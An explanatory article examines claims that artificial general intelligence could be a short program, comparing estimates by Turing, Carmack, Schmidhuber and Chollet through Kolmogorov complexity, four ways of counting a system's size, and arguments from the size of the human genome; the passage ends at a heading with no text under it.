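# Claims that artificial general intelligence will be a short program

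## What does it mean to call a general intelligence a short program?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could learn and do most of the intellectual tasks a person can, though definitions vary in how much they require. Several well-known programmers and researchers expect the source code of such a system to be short. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, spoke of tens of thousands of lines in a 2022 interview (transcript at Transcript.lol). Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works on neural networks, has put it at about ten lines of pseudocode. Pseudocode outlines a program informally for human readers, and computers can't run it.

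Figures like these are hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the system the speaker left out. A present-day AI system consists of program text, the software it runs on, data and a very large file of numbers, and the largest of these can be millions of times larger than the smallest.

### Source code, networks and weights

Source code is the text a programmer writes in a language such as Python or C. Another program, called a compiler or an interpreter, turns that text into instructions for the processor. In ordinary software, the source code specifies nearly all of the behaviour. For example, if a payroll program rounds to the nearest penny, a programmer can find the line that does the rounding and change it.

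A neural network is a long formula built from simple steps, mostly multiplication and addition. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, and outputs other numbers. The formula also contains adjustable numbers called weights. The programmer chooses the form of the formula, called its architecture, and gives the weights random starting values, which training then changes. Usually, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. After the computer has repeated this a great many times with different examples, the network does something useful, using weight values that no person wrote.

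A claim that AGI will be a short program is nearly always about the learning algorithm, the procedure that changes a system in response to data or experience. This procedure produces the trained model, which is a separate object with a different size. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, describes a model as consisting of an architecture, the learned parameters (chiefly the weights), and the code for running it.

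Almost no one writes an entire learning program from scratch. A framework, which is a general-purpose package such as PyTorch, provides the multiplication routines, the calculation of how each weight affects the error, and the code that spreads the work over many processors. The programmer writes the core code, which defines the model and how it learns, and calls the framework for the rest.

### Why lines are a poor unit

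A program's line count depends on its formatting, its language and the libraries it uses. A C loop that prints a greeting a hundred times fits on one line, but it takes four if the programmer puts each brace on its own line, and the computer does the same work either way. The choice of language changes the count far more. An operation that takes a few characters in APL, a very terse mathematical language, can take hundreds of lines of assembly, the notation closest to the processor's own instructions. One line of Python can import PyTorch, which contains far more code than most programs that use it.

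The measured length of a program depends heavily on the counting rules. In November 2025, Open Hub, a site that measures public codebases, listed the Firefox web browser at 32.7 million lines of code in 47 languages, or 44.7 million with comments and blank lines. In May 2026 it listed Firefox at 2.3 million. A change in which files the site scanned is a more likely reason for the drop than Mozilla, Firefox's maker, removing nine tenths of the browser's code in six months. Line counts are useful mainly for distinguishing orders of magnitude, such as a program of ten thousand lines from one of ten million.

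Description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language, is a better unit. It applies equally to code, data and weights, since all three are files, and it allows for compression, which removes most of the padding that makes one programmer's text longer than another's.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The shortest possible description length of an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, recounts. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. For a string of symbols x,

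K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where p ranges over programs and |p| is the length of p in bits. So K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million repetitions of "ab" has two million characters, and a program of a couple of dozen characters prints it. For a string of two million random letters there is almost certainly nothing much better than a program that contains the string and prints it.

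Most strings are of the second sort, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Bédard calculates that more than three quarters of all strings of a given length have no program that shortens them by more than two bits. Saying that something has a short program is therefore a substantial claim. Strictly, K is defined for a single string, while the claim about AGI concerns the length of the shortest program among all those that would learn as well as a person does.

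The definition depends on the choice of U, or in everyday terms on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Suppose a Lisp program prints x. Anyone can write an interpreter for Lisp in Python, put the Lisp program after it, and so obtain a Python program for x. The extra cost is the length of the interpreter, which is the same whatever x may be. The same trick works in the other direction, so there is a constant b with

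|K_Lisp(x) − K_Python(x)| ≤ b for every x.

Bédard remarks that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings. It matters a great deal for short ones, and the claim here is about a short program. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any string there is some machine on which that string has minimal complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to change an ordinary language in one respect, so that a certain very short program runs a certain long one. If a language had the command "think" and its interpreter contained a complete AGI, AGI would be a one-word program in that language.

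*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting that the choice between reasonable languages would change a program's length by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. At 40 characters to a line and eight bits to a character, a line of code is 320 bits, so hundreds of bits are about one to three lines, and tens of thousands are about thirty lines or more. Either difference is small for a program of 30,000 lines, or 9.6 million bits, but the larger one would exceed the entire length of a ten-line program. The shorter the program is claimed to be, the more the claim depends on the choice of language. A language in which "neural network" or "search all programs" is a single command already contains much of what the program would otherwise have to specify.

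There is also no general method for calculating the minimum. Suppose a program M could compute K(x) for any x. A second program could then use M to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some number B. This second program consists of M, a little extra code and the number B, which takes only about 2 log B bits to write down. For a large enough B, the whole program is shorter than B bits. But no program that short can print a string whose complexity exceeds B, so M cannot exist. A working AGI of 30,000 lines would prove that the minimum is no higher than that, but there is no general method for proving that a shorter one does not exist.

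### Four places to stop counting

The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Every statement about the size of an AI system is similarly conditional, because the speaker takes some things as given and counts only the rest. There are four natural choices of what to take as given.

The narrowest count includes only the core code. Even that boundary is unclear, because a program that learns needs other programs to supply its data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drew on experience at Google to report that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code", which carries data into and out of general-purpose packages. At that ratio, a system with 30,000 lines of machine-learning code would have 600,000 lines in total.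 The ratio illustrates how much code people can forget to count, but it varies between systems. The paper was about working products, and a research program can need much less surrounding code.

A wider count includes the framework, but one must again decide where to stop, since PyTorch needs a Python interpreter and the interpreter needs an operating system. People who quote small figures leave all this out because it already exists and serves every other program too. That is fair when estimating how much code remains to be written, but less so when judging how complicated the finished system is.

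The third count includes the data and the curriculum, meaning the selection and order of what the system learns from. Whether data is a kind of code is disputed, and the answer affects licensing. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* denies in its notes that training data is equivalent to source code, because practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. The definition still requires developers to publish the code that filtered their data and to describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The order of the data also matters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models learn better from English text in its normal order than in reverse, although both versions contain the same information by the classical measures.

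The finished system comes last. It consists of the weights, the code that runs them and the harness, the software that gives a trained model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It again excludes the training data, because a trained model runs without that data.

The last two counts are two ways of specifying nearly the same thing. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how different they can be. They imagined that Bob has a set of pictures and Alice must send him the correct label for each, using as few bits as possible. One of their sets was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Sending the labels without a model takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. Alice could instead send a trained network that predicts the labels, but at 32 bits per weight, the network alone took more than 428 million bits.

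In the other method, prequential coding, Alice sends no weights. She and Bob agree on a learning algorithm beforehand. She sends the first few labels uncompressed, and both of them train a network on those. She then encodes the next block of labels using the network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so she sends fewer bits when the network predicts well. Both retrain on everything so far, and the process repeats to the end of the set. The total was 45,300 bits, and Bob can then train a network that classifies 93.3 per cent of new images correctly. This total and the first method's may come from different networks, so the ratio between them, over nine thousand to one, is only rough. The total also excludes the pictures and the learning algorithm, which Bob already had.

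*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes the more general point that a receiver who has the algorithm and the data can fit the final model without receiving any more information.

The same holds in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), where the receiver, Bob, reconstructs the trained parameters once the last label has arrived. This saves bits but takes Bob computing time, and he gets exactly Alice's weights only if both use the same random starting values and the same arithmetic. Still, whoever has the code and the data needs very little more to specify the weights, so adding the size of the weights to the size of the data counts much of the same information twice.

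### One system, four sizes

For a worked example, we assume that a line of code averages 40 bytes, where a byte is eight bits, or one plain character. We assume 30,000 lines for the core code, which is within Carmack's range, and 25 million lines for the framework and the system software beneath it, which is about the size of a web browser. Guichard cites Mozilla's own figure of 21 million lines for Firefox in 2020, and the larger Open Hub count is 32.7 million. We also assume that the network has a trillion weights of two bytes each.

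*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 400 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. At roughly four bytes per token, the training data comes to about 68 terabytes of uncompressed text.

| Where one stops counting | Main contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Core code | 30,000 lines | 1.2 megabytes |
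| Core code and framework | 25 million lines | 1 gigabyte |
| Those plus data and curriculum | 17 trillion tokens | 68 terabytes |
| Finished system with its weights | 1 trillion weights | 2 terabytes |

The core code would fit on a floppy disk from the 1990s. The finished system is about 1.7 million times as large, and the data is more than thirty times larger still. All four rows describe one system, so a person who calls it tiny and a person who calls it vast may agree on all the facts. Carmack contrasted it with a browser or an operating system, which compares code with code and involves only the first two rows.

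None of the rows includes computation, because description length doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Finzi and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero learned from the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, and used no human games, so its data row is almost empty. Yet the trained networks are large and play better than any person. By Kolmogorov's measure they contain hardly more information than the rules and the algorithm, since a short program will produce them if it runs long enough. Finzi and colleagues reject that as an account of what the system learned. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. In their view, computation can create usable information that a short program contains only in principle.

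## Who has made such estimates, and what exactly did they say?

Most of these estimates were made in interviews or on podcasts. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave his in a 2017 interview with a consulting firm. John Carmack gave his on a podcast in 2022 and repeated it to a Dallas business news site in 2023. A figure attributed to François Chollet comes from a 2026 podcast. The oldest estimate is Alan Turing's, which appeared in a 1950 paper and was originally an estimate of a very long program.

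### Turing's sixty workers and the child machine

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing proposed a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

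Turing reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might fill that store, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". His arithmetic is right: 60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years is about 1.1 billion digits. At 320 bits to a line, a billion bits is roughly three million lines of present-day code.

Turing proposed a faster method, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He argued that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers who copy an adult mind directly have to write down the results of all three by hand. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped it had so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He assumed that teaching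 the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Turing gave no length for the child program. He noted that opinions might differ on how complicated it should be, since one could make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. He did not expect the first attempt to be good. Experimenters would have to try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He had taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a success.

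Later claims about short programs are nearly all claims about Turing's child machine, with the education left to be supplied separately.

### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

Carmack made his estimate in *John Carmack*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, when he was cutting back his work on virtual reality to concentrate on AI. He said that nobody could be certain, but that he wasn't crazy to think it likely that the code for AGI would be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". He added that one person could conceivably write that much, unlike a web browser or an operating system.

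His main reason in that interview was that recent progress had come from simple ideas, so the missing ones were probably simple too. He bet that fewer than six key insights remained and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He didn't claim to know what they were, but one candidate he mentioned was an overall reward that would sit above the rewards for particular tasks and give the system curiosity and goals of its own. He also thought that most of the ideas would turn out to be in the literature already, some in papers from the 1990s or earlier that people had forgotten because the networks of the time were too small for the ideas to work.

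Later in the conversation, Carmack said that a spy could steal all the code on a thumb drive, but would still have to build the right data centre and provide the right "life experience curriculum" before the system was worth anything. He guessed that a human-level system would need thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks, and might cost $1,000 an hour to run at first. He expected that price to fall to about a dollar within a couple of decades. His curriculum included children's television, video games and conversation with people. He wanted the system to run in real time, at about thirty frames a second, so that it could hold those conversations.

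We can't tell from the thumb drive exactly what Carmack counted as part of the program. An ordinary drive has room for the core code and for the framework and system software of the earlier worked example, but not for the trillion weights. Carmack listed the data centre and the curriculum as things the thief would still lack, so the system on the drive is evidently untrained.

He put the chance of "signs of life" of AGI by about 2030 at 55 to 60 per cent, up from the 50 per cent he had given a couple of years earlier. His example of signs of life was a toddler with a learning disability. A system would qualify if it could interact with a favourite television show or video game, and if it learned in an appreciably human way when people trained it. He thought the rest would follow, because an "army of engineers, cognitive scientists, developmental education people" could then work on training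 it. Unlike schoolteachers, they could return the system to an earlier saved state when a lesson went badly, or give two copies different lessons and keep the better result. The goal was a "universal remote worker" that could do anything a person does through a computer.

So the line count covers the toddler's capacity to learn but not what the army would go on to write, such as simulated classrooms, tests and software for comparing lessons. That could easily be longer than the original program.

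Carmack repeated the estimate in a 2023 *Exclusive Q&A* with Dallas Innovates, narrowing it slightly to "a few tens of thousands of lines of code". He said that some people don't like it when he says this. He compared the figure with 20 to 30 million lines for the Chrome browser and, according to Elon Musk, about 20 million for Twitter. His reasons now included the small size of human DNA and the code of existing AI systems, whose core he put at thousands of lines each. He acknowledged that those systems run on a large framework, which he did not count. This omission somewhat exaggerates the contrast with Chrome, because a browser's line count includes its own page-drawing engine and JavaScript interpreter.

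Dallas Innovates also recorded a different description of signs of life from Carmack. This time he described a being, running on computers, that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a level with humans, though it might not yet have much economic effect. This seems a good deal more advanced than a toddler with a learning disability, but his odds hardly changed. He gave about 60 per cent for 2030 and added an estimate of 95 per cent for 2050. He probably didn't intend either description as an exact threshold, so it would be a mistake to read the odds as a forecast of one well-defined event.

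Carmack has kept working towards the same goal, but he doesn't seem to have published a new estimate of the code's length. In September 2023 he announced a partnership with Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) said they aimed to have a prototype that showed signs of life by 2030. An online compilation of his remarks, *John Carmack*, attributes the odds of 60 and 95 per cent to a magazine piece of November 2025. Those are the 2023 numbers, so the magazine may have reprinted them.

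One of Carmack's conditions does seem to have shifted. In 2022 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AGI did not need a physical body, and that he would almost write off anyone who made one a cornerstone of their approach. He thought simulated worlds would be enough, and that working with real objects at real speed was an enormous handicap. By 2025 he had built a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), which describes his talk on the robot, he argued that AI researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the system acts. He had wanted real-time operation all along, so this is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. But a system that has to cope with delays, worn joysticks and a poor camera image may need mechanisms that it wouldn't need in a simulation. It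 is an open question whether those would add to the core code or only to the training.

### Schmidhuber's ten lines

Schmidhuber's estimate is about three thousand times smaller. In 2017 an interviewer for the Boston Consulting Group asked him to name a belief of his that 95 per cent of humanity would disagree with. He answered that since the 1970s and 1980s he had thought that intelligence was simple and that its essence would fit into a short code, "ten lines of pseudocode or something". Those lines would include everything needed "to build a continually self-improving system". He said his first concrete algorithms for this were in his 1987 diploma thesis, and that he thought the field was rather close to the final solution.

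The phrase "or something" suggests that he wasn't attached to the number ten. The words "essence" and "build" matter more, because a self-improving system changes its own methods. Ten lines could describe how it starts, and the later program might be any length. Carmack's program also produces something much larger than itself, but in his account that is a set of learned numbers, and he never suggests that the code would rewrite itself.

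Schmidhuber's definition of intelligence is also very broad. He told BCG that all intelligence, natural or artificial, is problem solving, and that the goal is a machine that can enter an unfamiliar environment and learn to solve more or less arbitrary problems there. Such a machine would need to be more capable than a remote worker who can do human jobs. Taken literally, however, the definition includes no time limit, and a method that eventually solves every problem may be much easier to write down than one that solves ordinary problems in a practical amount of time. Schmidhuber has theoretical grounds for expecting the general method to be short.

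Like Carmack, he left hardware out of his estimate. He said that the human cortex had about 100,000 times as many connections as one of the small artificial networks of the day, and that computing became ten times cheaper every five years. Five tenfold reductions take 25 years, so he expected that by 2041 a network with as many connections as a cortex would cost the same as one of those small networks. He thought larger networks on faster machines would give many superhuman results even without new algorithms.

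### The figure attributed to Chollet

François Chollet wrote Keras, a widely used deep-learning library, and created the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a system handles puzzles it hasn't seen before. The notes to Y Combinator's 2026 podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* list a chapter titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the interview, Chollet said that AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines working on a large knowledge base, and that it could arrive as early as 2030.

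A machine-made summary is weak evidence of anyone's exact words, and this one misspells the name of Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, throughout. The chapter title confirms that the subject came up and that the number discussed was 10,000, but it doesn't show how firmly Chollet committed himself.

The reasoning in the summary fits his research. Chollet wants a system that looks for the shortest set of explicit rules that accounts for the data, instead of a network with trained weights. Given data that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5, and 3 with 7, a network would adjust its weights until it produced roughly those answers, whereas a symbolic learner would look for the rule "double it and add one". The rule takes up far less space and also works for numbers that may not have been in the network's training data, such as a million. Finding such rules is the hard part, because gradient descent, the step-by-step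 adjustment used to train networks, needs quantities that can change a little at a time, and rules can't. Ndea is working on a replacement that it calls symbolic descent. According to Summify, Chollet gives this approach around a 10 to 15 per cent chance of success.

### Putting the figures side by side

The table gives each figure with the conditions attached to it.

| Speaker and date | Figure | What it counts | Stated conditions | Reasons given |
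|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 (adult mind) | A billion binary digits, or sixty workers for fifty years | Everything the finished machine needs in its store | Nothing thrown away; success means passing a five-minute typed test | His estimate of the storage needed and his own rate of programming |
| Turing, 1950 (child machine) | None; "rather little mechanism" | The program before teaching | Education comparable to a human child's; several attempts | The child's brain as a nearly blank notebook |
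| Schmidhuber, 2017 | About ten lines of pseudocode | The essence of a continually self-improving system | Much cheaper hardware for networks the size of a cortex | Intelligence is simple; his own work since 1987 |
| Carmack, 2022 | Tens of thousands of lines | The code that would fit on a thumb drive, untrained | Fewer than six new insights, thousands of GPUs, data, a curriculum | The simplicity of recent advances |
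| Carmack, 2023 | A few tens of thousands of lines | Core code without the framework | About half a dozen new insights; computing on a massive scale | The genome; the short core code of existing systems |
| Chollet, 2026 (second-hand) | Under 10,000 lines | The code that works on a knowledge base | A large knowledge base; a new way of learning | The shortest explanation of data generalises best |

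Converted into lines of code, the estimates range from ten to about three million, a factor of 300,000. Ray Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines, which he derived from the genome, is near the upper end. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the estimates count.

Turing's estimate of a billion digits is the clearest case. It covers the whole finished system, including everything an adult knows, so it doesn't imply that he thought intelligence very complicated. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, while the trillion weights in the earlier worked example take up two terabytes, or 16,000 times as much. Turing's estimate sounds large for a finished system only because he imagined people typing it all in. His child machine is the proper counterpart to Carmack's program, but he didn't estimate its size.

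Schmidhuber's and Carmack's estimates differ partly because Schmidhuber is counting lines of pseudocode and Carmack is counting lines of working code. The instruction "change each weight in the direction that reduces the error" takes one line of pseudocode. It takes many more in C, in which Carmack once wrote a neural network from scratch to make sure he understood this step. With a framework it takes one or two lines again. Ten lines of pseudocode could therefore become thousands of lines of working code without any new ideas, so the difference in line counts alone doesn't show that the two men disagree. The choice of language may not explain the whole gap, however, since Carmack expects half a dozen separate insights and Schmidhuber talks as if there were a single principle.

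Carmack and Chollet, by contrast, give similar figures for quite different programs. Their figures differ by a factor of only about three, which formatting and choice of programming language could explain. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the tools of deep learning would almost certainly lead to AGI, though some pieces were still missing. He envisions a small program that trains a large network. Chollet is trying to replace deep learning with something that yields concise rules, so he expects what the system learns to be compact too, apart from the knowledge base. If either is right about how AGI will work, the other's reason for expecting short code mostly no longer applies. Their agreement on the approximate length is therefore weaker evidence than two independent measurements of the same object would be.

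The speakers' definitions of AGI affect the numbers less than one might expect. A higher standard means more code if the program is written entirely by hand, because every additional skill needs its own instructions, but a program that learns may need only more teaching and computing. On Carmack's account, the toddler and the remote worker run the same core code. This is true only if the core already contains every mechanism that the harder tasks require, and in 2022 he thought that existing systems still lacked some of them, including long-term memory and learning that continues throughout the system's life. If many mechanisms are missing, a program that matches the toddler could be much shorter than one that matches the worker.

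### How much weight the remarks can bear

Most of these estimates are hunches explained to an interviewer. Carmack gave reasons for expecting a small program, but he didn't show why it would take 30,000 lines rather than 3,000 or 300,000. Schmidhuber offered his estimate of ten lines as an example of an unpopular opinion. All three modern speakers were working on the kind of system they described. That makes them well informed, but it also gives them a reason to think the problem manageable, since people who expect AGI to take fifty million lines of code are unlikely to start on it with a small team.

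No survey seems to have asked whether other researchers expect the code for AGI to be short. The closest was a survey of 475 AI experts in March 2025. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that it asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The answers don't show how long the experts expect the program to be. Someone who thinks scaling will work may expect a short program, because today's core code is short, and Chollet, who doubts that scaling will be enough, apparently expects an even shorter one.

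## Does the size of the human genome support the estimates?

Carmack's most concrete reason for expecting a short program is that people grow from a fairly short set of instructions. He told Dallas Innovates that a person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and that the part for the brain is only about 40 megabytes and "not tightly coded". The argument is that since people are intelligent, instructions of that length must be enough to produce intelligence. The resulting brain is far larger than the instructions, with about 86 billion neurons and up to 100 trillion connections.

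The argument from genome size puts an upper limit on the length of the program. If a genome produces an intelligent being, then instructions of that length can be enough, and shorter ones may exist. But the limit applies to a computer program only if the genome produces the being by itself, and it supports Carmack's estimate only if the two numbers are close.

### From base pairs to megabytes

DNA is a chain of units called base pairs. Each unit is one of four kinds, so recording it takes two bits. Laud, Menghani and Keralapura (2020), in *Genome Compression Against a Reference*, give 3.1 billion base pairs for a single set of human chromosomes, which comes to

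3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 megabytes.

Carmack is right that the human genome comes to less than a gigabyte of data. People carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, but the second set adds little information. Any two human genomes differ by less than 1 per cent, and Laud and colleagues note that a program that has one genome as a reference can store another in about 4 megabytes.

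Carmack did not explain where the 40 megabytes came from. It is about 5 per cent of 775, so he may have been estimating the brain's share of the raw sequence. Or he may have been remembering a calculation by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who starts from the compressed size of the genome. In Partisan Review's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that the brain's part came to 12 million bytes, about half of a compressed genome of 23 million. By 2010 he had roughly doubled both numbers. In remarks printed in Terasem Journals, he put the compressed genome at 50 to 100 million bytes. Half of that is 25 to 50 million bytes, a range that would include Carmack's 40 megabytes.

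The remark about loose coding may justify a smaller estimate if 40 megabytes is a share of the raw sequence, which could still contain a lot of redundancy. But if the figure comes from a calculation like Kurzweil's, compression has already removed the redundancy, and subtracting it again would be double counting.

No one has compressed the human genome nearly as much as Kurzweil claimed was possible. He said that lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original, would shrink it from 800 million bytes to about 50 million. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, report about 580 megabytes for a compressor that uses no reference genome. Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, compressed a complete human genome to about 539 megabytes, nearly eleven times Kurzweil's figure. This was the best result on a public benchmark,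 but it improved on the previous record by only about 4 megabytes. A much better compressor may be possible, but researchers have written more than forty specialised ones since 1993.

In Partisan Review, Kurzweil's main example of redundancy was a sequence called Alu that occurs 300,000 times. Alu is about 300 base pairs long, so 300,000 copies take up about 22 megabytes. If a compressor removed every copy but one, more than 750 megabytes of the genome would remain.

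However, much of what remains may be noise. DNA that has no effect on the body collects random mutations over the generations, and random sequences don't compress. A better measure of the instructions would be the amount of DNA that affects the person, but biologists disagree widely about how much that is. If it were a tenth of the genome, or 78 megabytes, and half of that concerned the brain, the total would be 39 megabytes, almost exactly Carmack's number. Kurzweil can't easily defend his figure this way, because he told Terasem Journals that so-called junk DNA isn't junk and that his compressed total included it.

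The brain's share is also uncertain. Many genes that the brain uses are active in other organs too, so there is no separate stretch of DNA to measure. *Neurogenomics and the role of a large mutational target on rapid behavioral change* presents evidence that genes active in the nervous system are relatively large, so the brain's share of the sequence may be larger than its share of genes. Forty megabytes is a reasonable guess, but so is a figure several times larger or smaller.

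### Kurzweil, Myers and what the genome specifies

Kurzweil gave the best-known version of his calculation at a conference in 2010. Ganapati reported in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* that Kurzweil's premise was that the design of the brain is in the genome. Kurzweil assigned half of the 50 million compressed bytes to the brain and converted that half, 25 million bytes, into a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it, so his million lines, like Carmack's tens of thousands, describe a system before training.

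The biologist P. Z. Myers rejected the premise in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, arguing that the genome is the data and development is the program. In his account, the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain then takes shape through interactions among cells, so anyone who wanted to get from DNA to a brain would have to simulate all of that development. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Its coding sequence takes 138 bytes uncompressed, and Myers estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12. But no one could tell from those bytes what RHEB does. Biologists had to discover by experiment how it acts on other proteins and so helps control how cells multiply.

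Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome (quoted in Myers, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, 2010). He said he had used the genome to answer people who thought that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He also pointed to the brain's repetitiveness. The cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) observed that both men agreed that no one could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size reveals anything about the brain's complexity.

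Myers thought the size of the genome did not support the estimates, because the amount of information in a genome doesn't limit the complexity of the process that develops from it. Later interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simpler than people think.

Kurzweil has the stronger argument about description length. The starting state, the rules and everything that enters from outside fully specify the result, however complicated it looks, so any information that isn't in the starting state or the rules has to come from chance or the environment. Myers pointed out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome does not specify the differences. If all that matters is that the neurons differ, a program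 can choose the differences at random, which takes very little code. Kurzweil suggested something similar in 2002, when he said that the genome sets the general pattern of connections in a region and leaves the details random until experience organises them. If particular differences matter because they store what a person has learned, they belong to the curriculum, which Carmack doesn't count. The games and operating systems in Myers's comparison also correspond to learned content.

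But Myers was right that the genome does not work alone. A fertilised egg already contains machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins, so in computing terms the cell is an interpreter and the genome is the program it runs. The genome includes genes for most of the machinery's parts, so adding the machinery's full size to the genome's would count those parts twice. Still, a working copy of the machinery has to exist before the genome can be read, much as a compiler written in its own language needs an earlier compiler to translate it.

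The genome also depends on chemistry that it does not encode. A gene specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein, and physical forces fold the chain into a working shape. To run a genome on a computer, a programmer would have to write software to simulate those forces. The basic laws might be short to write down, but simulating a growing body from them would be computationally infeasible, and faster approximations need more code or data. AlphaFold, one of the systems whose short code Carmack cited, needs trained weights to predict the shapes of many proteins.

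A programmer building AGI can try to reproduce what the brain does without simulating the chemistry of an embryo, but then the length of the genome is no longer a strict limit on the length of the program. The genome's instructions are in a language whose basic commands are proteins and cells, and the same mechanism could be much longer in Python. It could also be shorter, since multiplying two large tables of numbers takes one line of Python but would be very awkward to arrange with proteins. The constant in the invariance theorem would here be the length of an interpreter that imitates a living cell, which could easily be longer than Carmack's whole program.

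### The missing factor of thirty

If the translation adds no length and the 40-megabyte figure is correct, the program would have a million lines of code at 40 bytes a line, whereas Carmack expects a few tens of thousands. The table puts the figures on the same scale.

| Quantity | Size | Equivalent lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, uncompressed | 775 megabytes | 19 million |
| Whole genome, best lossless compression | 539 megabytes | 13 million |
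| Brain's share, Carmack | 40 megabytes | 1 million |
| Brain's share, Kurzweil in 2010 | 25 megabytes | 625,000 |
| Brain's share, Kurzweil in 2002 | 12 megabytes | 300,000 |
| A program in Carmack's range | 1.2 megabytes | 30,000 |

Every row is far below trillions of lines, so the size of the genome is enough to rebut the view Kurzweil was arguing against. Even the uncompressed total is no longer than the code of a web browser. But Carmack's estimate for the program is about 1/33 of his own figure for the brain's DNA, and he did not explain the difference.

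Loose coding can account for some of the gap between 40 megabytes and 30,000 lines. The best lossless compression shrinks the genome by a factor of about 1.4. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter combinations to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so each combination takes six bits to store but carries about 4.4 bits of information. Removing that redundancy would shrink the parts that code for proteins by another factor of 1.4. Together these savings reduce 40 megabytes to about 20, or half a million lines. To get down to 30,000, most of the remaining sequence would have to make no difference to the brain. That could be true if 40 megabytes is a share of the raw genome, but it is less likely if the figure already excludes useless DNA.

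Source code also contains redundancy. Ordinary file compression often reduces a program's text to a quarter of its length or less, so 30,000 lines may contain only about 300 kilobytes of information. A fair comparison would compress both the DNA and the code. Twenty megabytes of DNA is more than sixty times 300 kilobytes of code, so allowing for redundancy in both makes the difference larger.

A much simpler animal suggests that the limit may still be very loose. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the worm *C. elegans* has about 100 million base pairs and only 302 neurons. Its genome comes to 25 megabytes, while a table with one byte for every possible connection between two of its neurons would take about 91 kilobytes, so the genome is more than 250 times as long as the table. Most of the worm's DNA must be doing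 something else, or nothing. The length of the genome therefore greatly overstates the complexity of the worm's nervous system, and a thirtyfold error in the human case would not be surprising. But the worm's figure is for the whole genome, whereas Carmack had already excluded 95 per cent of ours.

### Learning and innate behaviour

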